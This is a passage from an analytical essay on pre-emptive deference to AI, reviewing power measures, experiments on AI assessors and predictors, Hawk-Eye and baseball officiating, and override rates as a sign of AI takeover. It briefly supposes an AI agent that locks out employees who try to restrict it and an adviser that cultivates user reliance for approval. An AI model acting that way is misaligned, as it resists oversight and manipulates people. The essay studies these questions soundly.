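POWER already includes a distribution of goals, so it needs a smaller addition: the environment, including B's choice, has to vary with the goal. The problem then becomes a game, because A faces someone who is reasoning about A. Turner and colleagues proved their theorems for a single agent in a fixed environment, so the theorems would need new proofs. POWER would also still measure how well A does, so it would not isolate the anticipatory effect. In the first row of the earlier table, letting B adapt left the average unchanged even though it changed the policy for almost every goal.

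The side-effect penalties need the capacity counterfactual, with a baseline in which A is absent and B knows it. That requires a model of how people would behave without the system, which is easiest to build while the system is new and researchers can still observe people who have never used it. Oberman warns that the baseline becomes less accurate with time, since people lose skills they no longer practise. After some years with an assistant, a driver who had to do without it would not drive as she did before she had one.

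Heitzig and Potham suggest something similar for a different purpose. They would have the system assume that it may stop working at any time, so that it doesn't make people too dependent on it. This would reduce pre-emptive deference only if people noticed that the system had stopped.

Heitzig and Potham's measure needs a belief counterfactual. An investigator could calculate B's power once with B's actual beliefs and once with correct ones. If A has no right to overturn, the results are 2.32 and 3.46 bits, so B's mistake reduces B's power by 1.14 bits. If the threat is real, the two results are the same. The investigator would have to model B's beliefs separately from B's habits and abilities, and find out what B believes by asking or by experiment. Heitzig and Potham worry that an AI system might adopt a convenient but inaccurate model of human behaviour. A system that wrongly assumed nobody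 was afraid of it would overestimate how much power people had.

Oberman's measure of the adviser's power would have to change the most. It would have to let B's conduct on rounds without a message depend on what B expects the adviser to say, while keeping the baseline as it is. The adviser's power could then be zero only if neither its messages nor people's expectations of them made a difference. In the original measure, limiting how much people follow the messages also limits the adviser's influence at each step, and the revised measure would lose this convenient property.

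The change would also affect the safeguards that Oberman recommends. He calculates that, under certain assumptions, an adviser rewarded for approval has no incentive to cultivate reliance in sessions of 15 rounds but has one in sessions of 16, so resetting the relationship often enough removes the incentive. In his model, the reset returns the person's reliance to a low level. In practice, a developer can erase what the system remembers about a person, but not what the person has come to expect from the system. Only evidence about actual users can show whether people defer to AI systems because of such expectations.

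## Whether people defer before an AI system acts

Many studies of deference to AI begin once a system has given an answer or an order. In *When Humans Obey AI*, for example, a chatbot told participants to cheat in a die-rolling task, and those who scored higher on a scale of obedience to AI behaved more dishonestly. Researchers can compare such an instruction with what people then did. Pre-emptive deference involves no instruction, so researchers have to compare people who expect an AI system to judge, predict or overrule them with people who don't.

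### Applicants who expect an AI assessor

*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports the largest set of such comparisons, with 12 studies and 13,342 participants. Most participants learned that either an AI or a person would assess them, then described themselves for a job, a college place or a place in a research participant pool. Those who expected an AI described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive before any assessor had seen their answers.

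One of the studies also included a group with no assessor. On a seven-point scale of how analytically people said they approached tasks, this group averaged 5.42, compared with 5.60 for people who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for those who expected an AI. Expecting a human assessor therefore raised the average by 0.18 points, and expecting an AI instead raised it by another 0.25.

These answers concerned an imagined application. In a later study, 1,789 online workers ranked four analytical and four intuitive attributes by how well each described them, knowing that the ranking would decide whether they entered a research pool. The ranks of the analytical four can add up to anything from 10, if they all come first, to 26, so a lower total means a more analytical self-description. The median was 18, an even balance, for workers who expected a person to assess them and 16 for those who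 expected an algorithm. This effect is small but can matter near a cut-off. Goergen and colleagues calculate that if an employer required an analytical score above 6, 27 per cent of participants would qualify only under AI assessment. Some of them would have met the requirement anyway, because people rarely answer the same questions identically twice.

Participants apparently made this change because they thought an AI would value analytical traits. To test this, Goergen and colleagues asked some people to write down why their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong. This comes close to testing how people would behave without that belief. The median then rose from 18 back to 20, the same as with a human assessor. But in a preliminary test, the exercise had removed only about half of the difference in belief, so the full return to 20 suggests that it also worked in some other way, perhaps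 by hinting at the answer the researchers wanted.

The evidence from real job seekers is weaker. Goergen and colleagues advertised two otherwise identical event-planner jobs on the freelancing site Upwork, and the 278 applicants rated themselves slightly more analytical when the advertisement mentioned an AI assessor (4.41 against 4.02 out of 7). The researchers could not guarantee that applicants were randomly assigned to the two advertisements. They also surveyed 1,421 job applicants who had taken a company's game-based tests. The company had not said who made the assessment, but most applicants suspected an algorithm. The more strongly applicants suspected one, the more they reported adjusting their behaviour, though the correlation was only 0.12.

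Observers had described this kind of conduct before these experiments. Bucher, Schou and Waldkirch wrote in 2021 about freelancers who comply in advance with a platform's algorithm, and Goergen and colleagues mention reports of people trying to "pacify" the assessor. These accounts are good for forming hypotheses, but they can't show how the same freelancers would have worked without the algorithm.

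### The same criteria with a different judge

Goergen and colleagues' participants had to guess what the assessor wanted. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) removed much of the guesswork by telling all 208 online workers, who were paid to write captions for 20 photographs, that the captions should be interesting, effortful and accurate. About half learned that ChatGPT would judge their captions, and the rest that a person would. A caption earned a dollar if it ranked in the top 30 per cent for its photograph among captions with the same kind of judge, so workers had no reason to change their effort if they thought one kind was more lenient.

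Workers who expected ChatGPT wrote longer captions (an average of 251 characters, compared with 229) in less time (85 seconds, compared with 94). They were also 9.7 percentage points more likely to use outside tools, though the researchers inferred tool use mainly from pasted text.

Almog and colleagues also report that captions written for ChatGPT were worse than captions of the same length written for a human judge. This finding is less certain, because the type of judge affected how long the captions were. Someone who writes a long caption for a human judge may be unusually diligent, so captions of equal length in the two groups may come from different kinds of workers.

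The experiment shows that the judge's identity can change people's work even when the stated criteria are the same. It does not show how closely workers follow the criteria, because everyone received the same ones.

### A prediction that nobody had made

In March 2026 Naito and Shirado finished a series of experiments on people who believed that an AI had predicted their choice (*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, 2026). The experiments adapted Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. Box A contained $1. Box B contained $3 if an AI system had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. Participants knew that the contents were already fixed. Taking both boxes therefore always paid $1 more than taking only Box B.

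In the first study, 41 of 100 people took only Box B when they thought an AI had made the prediction, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel had determined the contents. No system predicted anything, and the program always put $3 in Box B, so everyone who left Box A behind lost exactly one dollar. A second study of 601 people, also without real predictions, found a larger gap. In that study, 45 per cent gave up the dollar in one AI group and 42 per cent in another whose members had first chatted with the system, compared with 15.3 per cent with a random device.

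Naito and Shirado estimate that choosing one box reduced earnings by 10.7 to 42.9 per cent, depending on the supposed prediction. That estimate compares the AI groups with people who all take both boxes. But across the two studies, about 18 per cent of people gave up the dollar even when the device was random, compared with 43 per cent in the AI groups. Belief in an AI predictor therefore accounts for about 25 of those 43 percentage points.

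Naito and Shirado explain the result by saying that some people treat their own choice as evidence of what the AI has predicted. Some philosophers defend this reasoning, but it favours taking one box only if *p*, the probability that the prediction matches the choice, is above two-thirds. Taking only Box B pays 3*p* on average, and taking both pays 1 + 3(1 − *p*). In the second study, participants put the AI's accuracy at about 62 per cent on average, which is low enough that even this reasoning favours taking both. Those who took one box gave much the same estimate as those who took both.

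Confusion may explain part of the effect. One participant expected the AI to predict the careful choice, which was to take both boxes, and so did the opposite and took only Box B. But if the AI had predicted that, Box B would have been empty. All participants had passed a comprehension check, but some may still have been trying to outguess the system rather than conform to it.

Experience weakened the effect but did not remove it. In another study, people played five rounds and saw the result of each. When the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, the share who took only Box B fell but was still 30.6 per cent in the last round. That is twice the share in the random groups of the earlier study, although those people played only once.

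Naito and Shirado also asked 303 people about three imaginary situations. In one, a company has already decided whether to make a job offer, based on a prediction of whether the candidate will attend interviews elsewhere. Across the three situations, 26.7 per cent gave up the extra option when an AI made the prediction, 36.6 per cent when human experts made it, and 10.6 per cent when there was no prediction. Predictions by human experts therefore had the effect too, and here it was stronger. However, the comparison is flawed because only participants who read about a prediction learned that the company preferred candidates who did not look elsewhere. They may have declined the other interview to avoid displeasing a future employer.

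### Officials whom a machine can overrule

In some sports, an automated system can reverse a decision, as A can in the numerical model. In 2006 professional tennis began to let players challenge line calls, and the camera system Hawk-Eye upheld or overturned the challenged calls on a large screen. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, compared officials' original calls in 109 matches without these challenges and 589 matches with them. Hawk-Eye had recorded where the ball landed in both sets of matches.

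Once players could challenge calls, officials called more close balls in. The rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points for balls that landed up to 20 millimetres outside the line, and the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points for balls up to 20 millimetres inside it. This is probably because an overturned "out" call causes more trouble. If Hawk-Eye overturns an "in" call, the point is usually over. If it overturns an "out" call, play has already stopped, and the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, which can cause another argument.

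With challenges in use, officials shifted towards mistaken "in" calls, even though Hawk-Eye corrected 33.8 per cent of those near the line and only 21.6 per cent of mistaken "out" calls. They therefore do not seem simply to have been avoiding reversals. The shift makes sense if having an "out" call reversed was much more unpleasant for them. In the model, too, how bad a reversal is for B affects how much risk B takes.

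The matches with and without challenges came mostly from different tournaments. When Almog and colleagues used only tournaments they had observed both with and without challenges, the contrast between the two sides of the line shrank from 14.5 to 10.2 points, and they could no longer rule out chance. They also note that they cannot tell whether officials responded to a machine specifically or would have reacted the same way to any reviewer.

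Major League Baseball introduced a similar system in 2026 for judging whether a pitch passes through the strike zone. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, analysed more than four million pitches from 2015 to 2026 and found that umpires' calls in 2026 moved towards the automated zone by more than the earlier trend would predict. But the league changed the definition of the zone at the same time, and every umpire came under the new system at once. The umpires may have feared reversals, or they may have been applying the new definition.

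### Whose power it is

People in these cases anticipate different things, and what they anticipate affects who, if anyone, has power over them. The table sorts the cases, with B as the person who adjusts.

| What B anticipates | Example | Whose power |
|---|---|---|
| The system's verdict | An umpire who may be overruled | Mainly the operator's |
| The system's prediction | Someone who leaves a dollar in Box A | Nobody's, because B only imagines it |
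| The system's superior judgement | A doctor who expects software to know better | Usually nobody's, because B is relying on it |
| The system's own retaliation | An employee who fears that an AI agent will lock her out | The system's, if the threat is real |
| The employer's reaction | An employee who expects to have to explain a disagreement | The employer's |

An umpire who anticipates the automated verdict is responding to the league's choice of strike zone. The league spent seven years refining the system and chose to enforce a zone that differs from the one in the rulebook (*Inside Baseball*, 2026). If it had chosen a lower zone, umpires who wanted to avoid reversals would presumably have lowered theirs. Players also have some of this power, because they decide which calls the system reviews.

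Goergen and colleagues' applicants are a mixed case, because the employer has power over whether they adjust how they present themselves but not over which traits they emphasize. They try to please the assessor because the employer can reject them. But they chose to appear analytical because of a general belief about AI, and nobody had told them what the system valued. If the employer secretly reprogrammed it to reward intuition, they would still present themselves as analytical. When Goergen and colleagues told some participants that an AI would assess them first and a human would make the final decision, those participants' answers fell between those of the AI and human groups.

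In the experiments with boxes, the system's power was imagined, because the participants' belief did not depend on the system's aims or abilities. The researchers had the power, because they could exploit this belief and did. A company that actually made such predictions and announced them might gain real power over applicants, because it could choose which behavior to reward.

Deference to superior judgement is the hardest kind to observe before a system acts. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) discuss the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's "pre-emption thesis", according to which a trusted authority's view replaces a person's own weighing of the evidence. Using medicine as their example, they argue that AI systems that display apparent steps of reasoning encourage people to treat them as this kind of authority. Their argument is conceptual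 and concerns people reading a system's output. A doctor could rely on a system even earlier, for example by examining a scan less carefully because she expects the software to find whatever she misses.

The tennis data offer one check on that last idea. Almog and colleagues found no sign that officials became careless because they expected Hawk-Eye to correct them. The rate of mistakes within 100 millimetres of the line was 1.1 percentage points lower when calls could be challenged, though this difference could be due to chance. The finding may not apply to doctors, who expect to be corrected in private rather than in public.

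None of these experiments involved a system that could retaliate on its own. Suppose an AI agent controls access to a company's files and would lock out anyone who tried to restrict it. If the company did not want this and could not stop it, an employee who kept quiet to avoid being locked out would be deferring to the agent, not to her employer. If the company could stop it but chose not to, the company and the agent would share power over her. An employee who wrongly believed the agent would lock her out would again be responding to an imagined threat.

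An employer's reaction is much more familiar. A manager may follow the recommendation she expects from a system because her superiors bought it and will ask why she disagreed. She could then know that the system is inaccurate and still act the same way.

*The Age of Pre-emptive Power* (Tumin and Edelmann, 2025) uses a similar-sounding term for the opposite process, in which AI systems forecast what people will do and institutions act first. It locates this power in whole "socio-technical systems" of people, rules and machines. This reasonably describes how such power arises, but it does not identify which participant could change the result by wanting something else, as the league could in baseball.

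### Can a system without preferences have power?

By Nagel's definition, A has power over an outcome if A's preferences about that outcome cause it. One might object that a camera system has no preferences about tennis and a language model has none about job applicants, so neither can have power in this sense.

In many cases this objection is correct but changes little, because the preferences belong to the operator. The league wants a particular strike zone and uses an automated system to enforce it, so umpires who adjust to the system are adjusting to the league's preference.

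The word "preference" could also cover any disposition to react in a certain way, but the definition would then need some way to exclude a locked door, which people don't try to open because they expect it to stay shut. A defender of Nagel might use this broader sense for a judge who applies the law against his own wishes, and a scoring program that favours analytical answers would also have a preference in this sense.

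Under Kenton and colleagues' test, an agent is a system that would adapt if its actions had different effects. A fixed scoring program would not adapt, so, like the thermostat, it counts as an agent only together with its designers. An AI agent that pursues a goal, and finds another way when someone blocks the first, passes the test. If people knew its goal and would act differently if it had another, the goal would help explain their behavior in the same way a human preference would. This comparison doesn't require the system to be conscious. The objection therefore holds for Hawk-Eye, but not for every AI system.

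The case is harder when nobody wanted the criterion. Suppose a company trains a hiring system on its past decisions, and the system learns to give higher marks to longer answers, which the company neither wanted nor noticed. Applicants find out and write longer answers. The company's wish to select good candidates explains why applicants try to please the system, but no one's preference explains why the answers are long. On Nagel's definition, nobody has power over their length. The company is like the slow driver who unintentionally delays the cars behind him, except that once somebody points out the problem, the company will have to decide whether to keep the system as it is.

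### What a low override rate means

If people rarely overrule an AI system, this might suggest that they have given up control to it. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux suggests tracking how often humans override AI recommendations as one sign of whether they are losing the ability to make their own decisions. He emphasises trends over time and would also measure how long people have to decide and how many tasks the AI handles.

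A low rate can have several causes. The table gives invented figures for three offices that each handle 100 cases with the help of a system that makes recommendations.

| Office | Cases staff would decide differently on their own | Cases in which they notice that they disagree | Overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff agree with the system | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Staff rely on the system | 30 | 5 | 5 |
| Staff fear having to justify dissent | 30 | 30 | 5 |

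The override rate is 5 per cent in every office. In the first office, the system has changed nothing in the 95 cases that staff accept. In the second, people have stopped working out their own answers, so they miss 25 disagreements. In the third, they notice every disagreement but usually keep quiet. This example repeats Crowe's tally, with overrides in place of reversals.

There is some evidence that people accept recommendations for reasons other than agreement. In their tennis study, Almog and colleagues describe research by Albright on judges setting bail. Recommendations to be lenient affected the judges' decisions even when the information about risk was the same. This fits the idea that a recommendation protects a judge from blame if a decision turns out badly, but only if the judge followed it.

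Concern for reputation can also raise the override rate. Almog and colleagues cite an experiment in which people disregarded AI recommendations because of how following them would look, even though no money was at stake. In another, workers used AI less when an evaluator could see that they relied on it, and did worse as a result. So a high override rate does not prove that people are exercising independent judgement either.

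Asking people how much they trust the system may not show whether they defer to it before it acts. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of personalised AI advice, an agent changed people's decisions, but the researchers detected no corresponding change in how participants rated it. A lack of objection is similarly hard to interpret. As Lee and colleagues note, a baseball player who does not challenge an umpire's call may accept it, may not have noticed it was wrong, or may be saving his challenge for later.

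An investigator could tell the three offices apart by asking staff to record their own answers before seeing the recommendation. If staff worked out each case themselves, 5 answers would differ from the system's in the first office and about 30 in the others. The investigator could then stop requiring written reasons for an override. Overrides should then increase in the third office but not in the second, where staff would be more likely to respond to evidence of the system's mistakes.

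Even this procedure can miss pre-emptive deference. Staff who have used a system for a year may know what it will recommend and write that down as their own answer. Their answers would then match the system's in 95 cases out of 100, even though they wrote them before it had produced anything. Boudreaux says he sets out his own ideas before asking a model because he worries he will accept whatever it gives him. This keeps the model's answer from shaping those ideas, but he could still defer to the answer he expects.

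### A test with an announced criterion

A better test would vary what people expect of the reviewer and collect their work before the reviewer has produced anything. Suppose participants plan a project and must choose between a cautious version and a faster, riskier one. The researcher randomly assigns them to five groups. One group hears nothing about a review. A second learns that an AI system will review the plans and favour caution, and a third learns that it will favour speed. The other two hear the same about a human reviewer. The reviewers begin only after everyone has submitted a plan. All the figures below are invented.

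| What participants hear before choosing | AI reviewer | Human reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer favours caution | 55% choose caution | 52% choose caution |
| The reviewer favours speed | 35% choose caution | 38% choose caution |
| Difference | 20 points | 14 points |

With no review announced, 40 per cent choose caution.

The main result for the AI reviewer is the 20-point difference, a preference counterfactual that shows how far participants' choices follow the announced criterion. Comparing each AI group with the unreviewed group instead gives smaller differences, 15 points for caution and 5 for speed. These may be unequal because any review makes people about 5 points more cautious and the criterion then moves them 10 points in either direction, or because people find it easier to become more cautious than less. Adding a group that expected an AI review but did not know the criterion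 would help to decide between these explanations. If the first is right, 45 per cent of that group should choose caution.

Comparing the AI reviewer with a human one shows how much of the effect is specific to AI. In the invented results, people's choices shift by 20 points toward an AI's criterion and 14 points toward a human's, so only 6 points depend on the reviewer being an AI. Without the human groups, a researcher might attribute all 20 to the authority of AI. Those groups also help account for participants who choose what they think the experimenter wants, because the announcements give the same hint in both cases.

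The smaller difference is much harder to measure. By the usual standards, a researcher would need fewer than 100 people in each group to reliably detect a 20-point difference, but about 2,100 in each of the four reviewed groups to detect a 6-point difference between the effects of the two reviewers. Several of Goergen and colleagues' experiments had over 2,000 participants in total, so this study would be large but not impossible.

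The announcements should be true, so the researcher would need one AI reviewer that favours caution and another that favours speed, and the review should affect participants' pay. Otherwise the test would measure only imagined power, as the experiments with boxes did. Participants should also have no access to a chatbot while they choose. In the captioning experiment by Almog and colleagues, people who expected an AI judge were more likely to use outside tools. A participant who asked a chatbot what the reviewer prefers would be responding to something an AI had already produced.

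The researcher could add groups to find out why people follow the criterion. If the AI's review had no effect on pay and nobody else saw it, people who feared its consequences would stop following the criterion, while those who trusted the AI's judgement would continue. The researcher could also vary whether a manager reads the review, to test whether people care about the system or the employer. If the 20 points appeared only when a manager read it, the employer's reaction would more likely be the explanation.

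The test would show that an announced criterion can change people's choices, but not how often this happens in ordinary work, where people usually have to guess what a system favours. It also could not measure deference that every group shares. The 40 per cent who choose caution with no review announced may already include people who have learned from other AI systems to be careful, and there may be no comparable group without that experience. A test with two options also cannot detect a plan that someone never thought worth proposing. A researcher could instead let participants write as many proposals as they like and count them. A lower count under review would show that they were holding back, but not what they would have proposed.
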